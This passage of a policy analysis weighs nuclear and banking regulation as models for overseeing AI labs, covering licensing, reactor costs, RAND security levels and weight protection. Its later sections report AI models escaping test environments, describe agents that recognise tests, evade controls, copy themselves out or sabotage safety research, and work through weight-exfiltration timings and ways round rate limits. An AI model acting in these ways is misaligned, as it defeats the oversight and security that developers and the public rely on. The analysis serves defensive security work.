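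Gibbons does accept one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. That warning is closer to an argument for outside oversight of labs than against it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects other objections. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Software is hard to detect. AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Countries also do not agree about its dangers the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

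AI models are replaced much faster than reactors, which makes nuclear-style licensing hard to apply to them. The NRC licenses a new reactor for 40 years, while a lab may release several models in a year. If a regulator took two years to review each model, customers would no longer want it by the time it was approved.

A model is also much easier to copy than a reactor. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries can fairly easily spot large movements of reactors, fuel and scientists across borders. Once a developer openly releases a model, governments can do very little to stop its spread.

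Finally, AI has no long record of accidents, so estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are very uncertain. By contrast, more than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2015, so examiners have plenty of evidence about what a bank looks like before it fails.

Some of these objections do not apply to banking, because banks are private companies that change quickly and depend on software. But examiners can compare a bank's loans and losses in dollars under common accounting rules, while labs have no similar common measure of how dangerous a model is.

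Some critics have proposed other analogies. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, as an example of steering a revolutionary technology toward public benefit. This analogy also fits AI imperfectly, because the project's scientists agreed to publish long stretches of DNA sequence within a day, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless.

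### Preparing society for powerful AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a fuller alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, strict controls at a few leading labs would protect the public only until other developers caught up. They favor many kinds of defense and want the most neglected one, resilience, to become central. Resilience means that hospitals, power companies and other institutions can withstand and recover from attacks and failures.

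In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better email filters may prevent more fraud than better training of a model, because the model often cannot tell whether someone requesting a persuasive email is a marketer or a fraudster. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems, and one flaw could affect them all.

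Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, want serious reform of institutions, and criticize people who favor the status quo for its own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would give defenders time to adapt. Much of the disagreement between Kapoor and colleagues and supporters of licensing is about how much time there will be.

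Building resilience is slow too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Some harms would also happen faster than good defenses could respond. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but even a very fast vaccine program takes months. Stronger defenses at Hugging Face might have kept out OpenAI's agents, but containing those agents inside OpenAI would have protected every possible target. Resilience seems more useful as an addition to controls on labs than as a replacement for them.

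### What made reactors expensive

People who oppose licensing AI often say that regulation killed nuclear power in the United States. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued this in detail in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*. He reported that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41 percent, concrete by 27 percent, piping by 50 percent and electrical cable by 36 percent. Average construction time grew from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, so utilities paid interest for longer before they sold any electricity. Cohen estimated that, apart from inflation, regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant.

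Rule changes during construction were especially expensive because workers had to redesign or tear out what they had already built. Devanney, the critic of INPO, also blames high costs on the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that if a plant becomes cheaper to run, its owner can afford more protection, so regulators can call more protection reasonable, and the savings never reach customers. An AI law that required every reasonable precaution could have the same problem, since the largest labs can afford almost anything.

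Expensive reactors also lead to deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. When high costs led a utility to build a coal plant instead of a reactor, the pollution probably killed some people, but nobody counted their deaths as a failure of nuclear regulation. A regulator that delayed a useful AI model might likewise delay a medical treatment without the patients ever knowing.

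Other researchers think Cohen blamed regulation for too much. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalyn Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of a plant using five decades of American data. Soft costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the rise. At recent projects, labor productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected.

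Despite that evidence, regulators may be partly responsible. Some supervisors were there to document that the work met nuclear standards, and some of the lost productivity probably came from workers waiting for approvals.

Comparisons with other countries suggest that regulation need not be so costly. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Among US reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled. In South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, costs fell over time.

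Standardization may be part of the explanation. In 2015, Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel compared reactor construction costs in France and the United States, and found that builders learned from earlier projects only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. American utilities had ordered many different designs from many firms. The utilities also overestimated demand for electricity, which grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after that year. This slump began several years before Three Mile Island, so the tougher rules that followed the accident cannot have been its original cause.

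The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had several of these problems. Their owners expected to pay about $14 billion for the pair but spent more than $30 billion. The second reactor started commercial operation in 2024, about seven years late. Builders began work before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed, because the NRC required changes to the building around the reactor to help it survive an aircraft impact.

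On balance, regulation substantially raised the cost of American reactors, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the increase. Its effect on AI would also be different, because safety rules for software do not add building materials. Delay is likely to matter more than expense, because a leading AI lab could afford a costly application but could not wait years for approval. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing an application to have its first design approved, and the NRC's technical review took about three and a half years.

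Stable rules would help, since rule changes partway through projects caused many of the problems in nuclear construction. But an AI regulator would probably have to change its rules often to keep up with the technology.

### The overhaul of American reactor rules

The American government now agrees with much of the complaint about nuclear regulation. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the costs. He told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule and the assumption behind it that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer.

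The agency proposed most of the new rules in 2026. In July it published a 553-page licensing proposal, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The public could comment on eight proposals in July and August (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). Another broad proposal, made in September, would remove requirements the NRC considers outdated, allow more flexibility and make more use of risk estimates, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). It would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

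In October the NRC finished the first major reactor rule under the order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies may now support a license application with test results from demonstration reactors run for the Energy Department or the Pentagon. They must identify any differences in design or location between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. This rule, at least, makes evidence easier to supply, but companies still bear the burden of showing that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements.

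Congress may go further. In September, a House committee unanimously approved six bills on subjects including licensing hearings, independent technical review and NRC staffing. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, thinks their success will depend on whether the agency can become more efficient while preserving safety oversight and public confidence. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) gives a similar warning about the changes at the NRC.

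Opponents believe the government is already sacrificing nuclear safety. ProPublica reports that officials have forced out career experts and are rewriting thousands of pages of regulations "at a sprint". The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that a White House office now oversees the commission's rulemaking. An analysis in Just Security warns against once again combining the regulation and promotion of nuclear power.

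AI companies are partly responsible for the pressure on nuclear regulators. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), labs' claims that they urgently need electricity have pushed regulators to reconsider established methods of protecting people from radiation, even though they have no well-tested replacements.

The overhaul is weak evidence that the old rules cost more than they were worth. It reflects the views of an administration that wants more reactors, and nobody yet knows whether the new rules will make plants cheaper or less safe. But it should worry anyone who wants an AI regulator modeled on the NRC. If AI companies' demand for electricity can help loosen the rules for reactors, the same companies might have even more influence over an agency that regulates them directly.

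### The burden on small banks

In banking, the most common complaint is that compliance has a large fixed cost. Small and large banks both need someone who understands the rules, but a small bank has less income to pay that person. *Scale Matters* (2016), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a national survey of community banks to measure the difference. Compliance made up 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The banks estimated these costs themselves and may have exaggerated them, but exaggeration would not easily explain why the share was three times as large at the smallest banks.

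In 2013 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis calculated that if new rules forced each bank to hire two more people, about a third of banks with less than $50 million in assets would become unprofitable.

Regulation may also discourage people from starting banks. Americans founded more than 100 a year between 1990 and 2008 but fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013, after the financial crisis led to tougher rules. *Where Are All the New Banks?*, a paper by Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. As with reactors, regulation seems to be a cause but not the main one.

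There is also evidence that closer supervision of large banks is worthwhile. Examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares these banks with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

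The leading AI labs are much more like large banks than small ones, so they could probably afford an examiner, but a university or a start-up might not be able to. SAFE-AI deals with this by setting lighter duties for developers that use less computing power, but a company about to cross the threshold would still face a large new expense just as it began to compete with the leaders.

Mitch and colleagues rate the burden of their four options for AI security.

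| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval of AI for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-run certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The pattern partly supports skeptics, because the options that protect best also burden companies most. But the ratings are the RAND team's judgments, not measured costs, so we can't tell from them whether the extra security justifies the burden. A lab could at least avoid the burden of approval for federal use by giving up government customers, but it would then avoid the security checks too.

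### Replies to the skeptics

Hatz thinks the critics misunderstand how researchers use nuclear history. In the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike.

Nuclear history is a source of concepts such as deterrence and arms-race dynamics. One team combined models of arms races and patent races to study competition in AI. They found that investing in safety could sometimes increase risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

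The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

The third use is to make ambitious ideas respectable. In 1946 a group of American officials and advisers proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed, but because serious people considered it, international control of AI is easier to discuss.

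These examples show that nuclear history can improve people's thinking about AI. They are less useful to someone who wants to copy a licensing system. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity than these three uses do. Her method also favors the comparison, because she included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. That would have excluded most researchers who thought this history held no lessons for AI.

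Defenders reply more directly that nuclear power plants are a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Many of the critics Hatz cites were objecting to proposals based on weapons treaties or on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A power plant, by contrast, is a useful civilian facility that a company runs at a known location. Bhardwaj and Robinson, the former OpenAI employee in Chen's article, both use the nuclear power industry as their model. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), even LaRoche and Panda, who have doubts about comparisons with nuclear weapons, think governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

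One objection to borrowing from nuclear power is that private companies build AI. Emily de La Bruyère (2025) answers it well, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 helped the United States innovate and lead by putting private companies under a single federal regulator. But unlike with AI, the government already owned the nuclear fuel and much of the knowledge, so it could set conditions before a private industry existed.

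Frontier AI's lack of an accident record is not a decisive objection. The first private reactors had almost no operating history, and regulators compensated with wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and sites away from cities. But they knew the main danger was a release of radioactive material, which they could measure. An AI regulator would have to guard against several kinds of harm that are much harder to measure.

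The objection about speed is still strong against licensing each model, but it is weaker against bank-style supervision, because examiners do not have to wait for a finished model.

Defenders have no good answer to the objection about general-purpose models that anyone can download. An American license would not bind a foreign company that publishes its weights, and an inspector at a lab cannot watch what users later do with a copy. Strict rules for the leading labs could still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, giving hospitals and power companies time to build the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want. The length of the delay would depend on how far freely available models lag behind the leading ones.

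## Whether security controls for reactors and payment systems can protect model weights

A lab can copy a single control, such as staff vetting or sealed hardware, without waiting for Congress to create a regulator, so doubts about licensing AI don't show that the controls would fail. Most of these controls protect either a physical material, such as plutonium, or a small secret, such as the key that encrypts a bank card's PIN. Model weights are a large file that many machines have to read all day, so some of the controls suit them much better than others.

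### The security levels and where labs stand

RAND (2024) introduced the security levels. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies, and listed the measures a lab would probably need at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

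RAND offered its lists as guidance, not as a formal standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from the labs, published the first draft of a formal standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chips, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force's web edition (2026) contains 43 controls in 10 families. The standard places the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, within a larger network that has no connection to the internet.

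A lab could not run a public chatbot from such a network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research and gets most of its models' value from using them internally.

No leading lab has publicly claimed to be at SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to a separate scale from RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers both misuse of its models and theft of their weights. The security measures are meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. ASL-3 therefore seems to fall somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. That recommendation applies to future models,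 so outsiders can't infer from it how secure the company is today.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). One reason was RAND's judgment that a company could not reach the highest security level without help. By April, Anthropic had started several ambitious research projects, including work on stronger security. That spring it also disclosed errors in its processes, including those for security, that it had found while developing its Mythos Preview model. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but it said the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable ones.

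### Mock attacks on plants and banks

Guards at a nuclear plant prepare for a defined threat, called the design basis threat. The public version of the NRC's rule describes a group of well-trained attackers who carry weapons and explosives, are willing to die, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret.

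The NRC runs a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits. The attackers try to reach a "target set", a group of pumps, cables or other equipment whose combined loss could damage the reactor core. If they succeed, the plant has to fix the weakness or put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

RAND's levels give labs a rough equivalent of the design basis threat, but with a much stronger attacker. American rules do not require a reactor's owner to defend the plant against an enemy government, because that is the military's job. To meet SL4 or SL5, a private company must withstand foreign intelligence services. This difference seriously weakens the analogy and supports RAND's view that labs will need government help.

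Mock attacks also become less informative as the simulated attacker gets larger. A few dozen people can realistically simulate a small group of gunmen, but no test team can simulate 1,000 specialists working for years. A lab is clearly not at SL5 if a test team steals the weights, but it could still be far below SL5 even if the team fails.

Banks use a form of testing that suits AI labs better. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, which other industries later copied. One firm studies which groups are likely to attack a particular bank and how they work. A second firm then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice an intruder. Afterward the testers and the security staff review what happened, and the bank agrees with its regulator on a plan to fix the weaknesses.

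The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the EU's most important financial firms to run such tests, usually every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the bank can help them, for example by giving them a working account, so that they can test the next barrier.

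RAND recommends much the same for labs. From SL3 upward, a well-funded outside team of testers would get the lab's designs, its code and an employee's credentials. At SL4 the lab would also check that the weights are still isolated by running software beside them that keeps trying to reach the internet. A lab could have testers try to steal a fake file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft would not leak the real model.

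This method transfers well because labs, like banks, run on computer networks that hackers can probe. But the public record of attacks on labs is thin, so a firm writing realistic scenarios would have to guess more than it would for a bank. Tests in which an AI model plays the hacker also create risks. Three of the break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during such tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment.

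### Vetting employees and watching them afterward

Before a nuclear worker can enter a plant's protected area alone, the operator checks the person's identity, criminal record, credit and past jobs, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and coworkers learn to report unusual behavior. Each year the operator runs enough random drug and alcohol tests to cover half the workforce. The observation continues because someone trustworthy when hired may later fall into debt or receive threats.

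To help detect fraud, many banks require employees in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks of vacation. Some frauds need daily attention to stay hidden, so having someone else do the work tends to expose them.

At SL3, RAND recommends that every six months labs screen everyone with access to the weights. At SL4, it recommends something comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. In support, it cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The finding is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way.

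Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. Employees would fill out a form modeled on the one for government security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on the job's level. People in the more sensitive jobs would also report foreign contacts and travel plans, and those in the most sensitive jobs would accept limits on where they could work next.

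A private company can't search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to stop a determined state. Nuclear plants have an advantage because federal law lets them send workers' fingerprints to the FBI through the NRC. Labs also recruit researchers worldwide, and the draft leaves open how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit monitoring.

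These controls would be easier to apply if fewer people had access to the weights. Under RAND's SL3 list, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could copy them. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

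### Two-person control

At sites that hold weapons-grade nuclear material, nobody may be alone with it. Banks apply the same idea to large payments, which one employee enters and another approves. Payment companies also split important encryption keys among employees so that no one can reconstruct a key alone.

Anthropic included two-party authorization for weight access in its ASL-3 controls. RAND wants at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve any full copy of the weights. The SL5 draft would require two people with the highest clearance to be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the network.

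Unlike the physical version, digital two-person approval can be defeated by a thief who takes over two employees' computers, requests a change from one and approves it from the other. To counter this, RAND recommends at SL4 that changes to the code controlling access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that other employees have time to see and block them.

Two-person control can also overload reviewers. A guard can easily see a colleague pick up a container of plutonium, but an engineer who reviews dozens of code changes a day may approve some without understanding them. Two-person control therefore works best for rare and obvious actions, such as copying the full weights to a new data center.

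### Keys that never leave their box

When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the machine encrypts it and sends it to the bank. There, a sealed computer called a hardware security module checks the PIN and returns yes or no. The module never reveals its secret key, even to the bank's administrators, and erases the key if someone tries to open the module.

Labs can already keep the keys that decrypt their weights in hardware security modules. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker can try to steal them from the chips' memory without the key. RAND therefore recommends developing a similar device that would hold the model itself and output only its answers, though it knew of none in 2024. Such a device would have to protect far more data than a key module does. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, while a model with a trillion parameters at one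 byte each is about 30 billion times larger and has to run across many chips.

Chipmakers offer partial protection for model weights through confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. Engineers also have to prevent attackers from leaking data by combining operations that are harmless on their own. New chip features take years to design, so labs that want them by 2028 need to request them now.

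Even hardware that made a model's weights impossible to copy would not stop an intruder from using the model. The intruder could ask it dangerous questions or collect enough answers to train an imitation. Banks have the same problem, because a thief with the right access can get a hardware security module to authorize a false payment without seeing the key.

### Accounting for plutonium and metering weights

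A plant that processes plutonium regularly measures its stock and compares the result with its records. Suppose it starts the month with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 80. It should have 520 kilograms left. If it measures only 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. (The method is imperfect even here. A measurement error of 1 percent would be more than 5 kilograms, so plants also rely on seals, cameras and guards.)

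This method can't detect copied weights, because the lab still has everything it had before. The nearest equivalent is to measure how much data leaves the network. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include limits on the rate of outgoing data, which take advantage of weights being much larger than most of what a lab needs to send out.

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out over a network at 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. A thief can shorten this by compressing the file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, which halves the time. Many large models also consist of specialized parts that aren't all used at once, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen.

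| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At RAND's SL4 limit (5 percent of the full file per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 20 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 67 minutes | 10 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 0.125 terabytes | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 2.5 years |

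Because thieves may find ways to shrink the weights file further, RAND advises labs to set their transfer limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. At 10 megabits per second, a file a tenth of the size would take 22 hours to steal.

A speed limit only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice it before the transfer finishes. A security team can investigate a strange data flow over nine days but probably not in 17 minutes. A patient thief might also use only a tenth of the available speed and hide among legitimate traffic for three months. RAND therefore limits the yearly total at SL4 and wants the limit built into the hardware, for example with a cable that can carry only so much data, because an intruder who controls all the software still can't change it.

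RAND's SL5 rule for an isolated network allows up to 50 gigabytes of data a month to leave, in any form. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in 20 months, and the smallest file in the table in less than three. The rule alone would probably be too weak for a model of this size, but SL5 also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves.

The main difficulty with limiting output is that customers need it. Suppose a lab's models produce a trillion tokens (short pieces of words) a day, at about four bytes each. That is four terabytes of text a day, or four times the size of the weights. Splitting the work evenly among 100 isolated sites would cut each site's output to 40 gigabytes a day, but the lab would then have 100 copies of the weights to guard. RAND also recommends running public services through an interface that can pass only text, which makes smuggling out weights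 harder but not impossible. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use.

The method is more promising for models that a lab uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. Their approach still depends on the weights being much larger than everything the lab needs to send out, an assumption that will fail if small models become dangerous.

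Metering does even less to protect research ideas. A 10-megabyte document describing a new training method would take eight seconds to transfer at 10 megabits per second, and an employee could just remember the main points. A follow-up RAND study found such ideas far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Layers that fail separately

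A reactor has several barriers between its radioactive material and the public. Ceramic pellets hold most of the material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. This defense in depth fails if one event can defeat several layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned cables serving many of the plant's safety systems, including emergency cooling.

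RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should keep the weights secure even if all the others fail. Testers attack every layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test.

Eight independent layers would be very hard to build in software. If the same login system controls a lab's firewall, stored weights and alarms, a thief who takes over that system has defeated all three. Thiergart and colleagues address part of this problem by putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one brand does not expose the traffic. A physical limit on outgoing data is also fairly independent of the software layers, which is a good reason to include one despite its drawbacks.

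A reactor's core stays inside all of its barriers, but a researcher who copies a model to an ordinary server puts that copy outside most of a lab's protections, however many there are. Keeping track of every copy is therefore one of the most useful things a lab can do, and it needs no new technology. RAND expects labs to monitor copies at SL2 and to stop employees from making their own at SL3.

### What strong security would cost research

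The usual argument against very strong security is that it would slow research badly. Scientists would wait for permission to run experiments, discuss their work with fewer colleagues and have less freedom to use the newest models as assistants. Safety research might suffer the most, because much of it involves studying the most capable model available. Popular software for examining the inner workings of models needs full access to the weights, which RAND acknowledges breaks even its SL3 rules.

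The SL5 draft would go further by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves, where researchers could run only code that the lab had already tested and signed. It would also bar direct network links between enclaves, so a lab that trains one model across several data centers might have to carry encrypted disks between them, perhaps every day. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across data centers may become infeasible, and they are looking for alternatives.

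Supporters reply that most researchers don't need unlimited access. RAND describes an interface that lets them adjust a model's behavior without reading its weights, and another that lets each approved researcher take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. Fifty people working together would need 20 months, or two months if they needed only a tenth of it. In the SL5 design, AI models can also run experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves, using code that no human has fully reviewed.

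The SL5 Task Force also wants to delay the worst of the inconvenience by having labs prepare the buildings, chips and staff now, so that they can switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. The delay makes the inconvenience easier to accept, but a lab racing its competitors may decide to switch too late. Researchers who study models' inner workings may still have to work more slowly.

A lab can still benefit from security below SL5. Moving from SL2 to SL4 would stop most criminal groups and many routine state operations, even if the most capable intelligence services could get in.

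### When the insider is an AI agent

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no controls specifically for this threat, but many of its general controls would help. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or an AI agent is trying to send the weights out.

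Personnel controls need the most rethinking when they are applied to AI agents. Nobody can check an agent's past employers or credit, and the threat of prison won't deter it. The developer can test the agent instead, and in some ways can learn more about it than any employer could about a person. The developer can put the agent through thousands of staged temptations, record everything it does and read its written reasoning. But the agent may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

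Agents that run on the same model also share its faults. When one bank teller is dishonest, the others are probably still honest, but if a lab's model has a hidden tendency to evade controls, thousands of copies may have it at once. A second copy of the model therefore can't serve as the second person in two-person control. A human, or at least a differently trained model, should approve the most sensitive actions. Agents also work much faster than people, so RAND's 24-hour wait becomes more valuable, provided that humans use the time to check what the agents are doing.

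An agent could do serious harm without sending anything outside the company's network. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines eight main ways a model might raise the chance of a catastrophe. In one, the model copies itself out of the company. In others, it tampers with safety research or the training data of later models, or a copy keeps running on the company's own computers without authorization. A meter at the edge of the network would not detect these internal actions. In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of such sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model as very low but not negligible.

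The accounting method used for plutonium may work better for detecting unauthorized copies running inside the company than for detecting stolen weights. A file can be copied without losing the original, but a chip running one job has less capacity for another. The lab knows how many chips it has, so it could regularly compare the work they are doing with the jobs people have approved. A copy running in secret would show up as missing computing power, unless the agent could also alter the records.

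## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough for numerical limits

A lab could adopt every control on RAND's lists and still not know how much risk remained. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors estimate the remaining risk in numbers and compare it with a limit. In their affirmative-safety proposal, Wasil and colleagues want AI regulators to do the same, with sample limits as low as 1 in 100,000. Such a limit is useful only if a regulator can tell whether a lab is meeting it.

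### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate the risk just by counting them. Probabilistic risk assessment instead builds the estimate from more common events, such as a pump failing to start.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 25 years. Both emergency generators then fail 1 time in 500, and when they do, 1 time in 10 the crew fails to restore power before the reactor core is damaged. Multiplying these numbers (1/25 × 1/500 × 1/10) gives core damage by this route once every 125,000 years.

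A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes. If each generator fails independently 1 time in 50, both fail by coincidence 1 time in 2,500. But the generators share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel stops both 1 time in 625. Adding these chances gives the 1 in 500 in the event tree. The plant's owner can see from this that a second fuel tank would help more than better generators.

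Analysts add up many such sequences to estimate how often a plant's core would be damaged. The NRC's benchmark is once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If all 95 or so American reactors were at the benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

The benchmark is a practical stand-in for the safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. Under those goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than a tenth of a percent to its neighbors' ordinary risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. The NRC mainly uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough. A plant does not automatically lose its license if its estimated risk is too high.

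### How banks measure and absorb losses

Banks can check their estimates much more often, because they make a profit or loss every trading day. Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. JPMorgan's new model halved this figure in 2012. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $100 million should lose more than that on two or three of the year's 250 or so trading days. The measure doesn't show how much more, so the loss on one of those days could be $101 million or $5 billion.

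Banks therefore also need capital, which is funding they do not have to repay. A bank with $100 billion of loans, funded by $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of capital, can lose $8 billion before its depositors are in danger. A capital buffer is capital held above the legal minimum.

International rules from the late 1990s required banks that used their own models to hold capital of at least three times their ten-day value at risk. Supervisors compared the estimates with actual results over 250 days, and a bank whose losses exceeded its estimate too often had to hold more capital. This gave banks a reason not to underestimate their risk, but the comparison works only for losses that happen often enough to count.

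For rarer losses, supervisors use stress tests, which check whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession.

### Why extra barriers may add little safety

Suppose a lab has three barriers against a dangerous act by one of its AI agents, and each barrier fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000.

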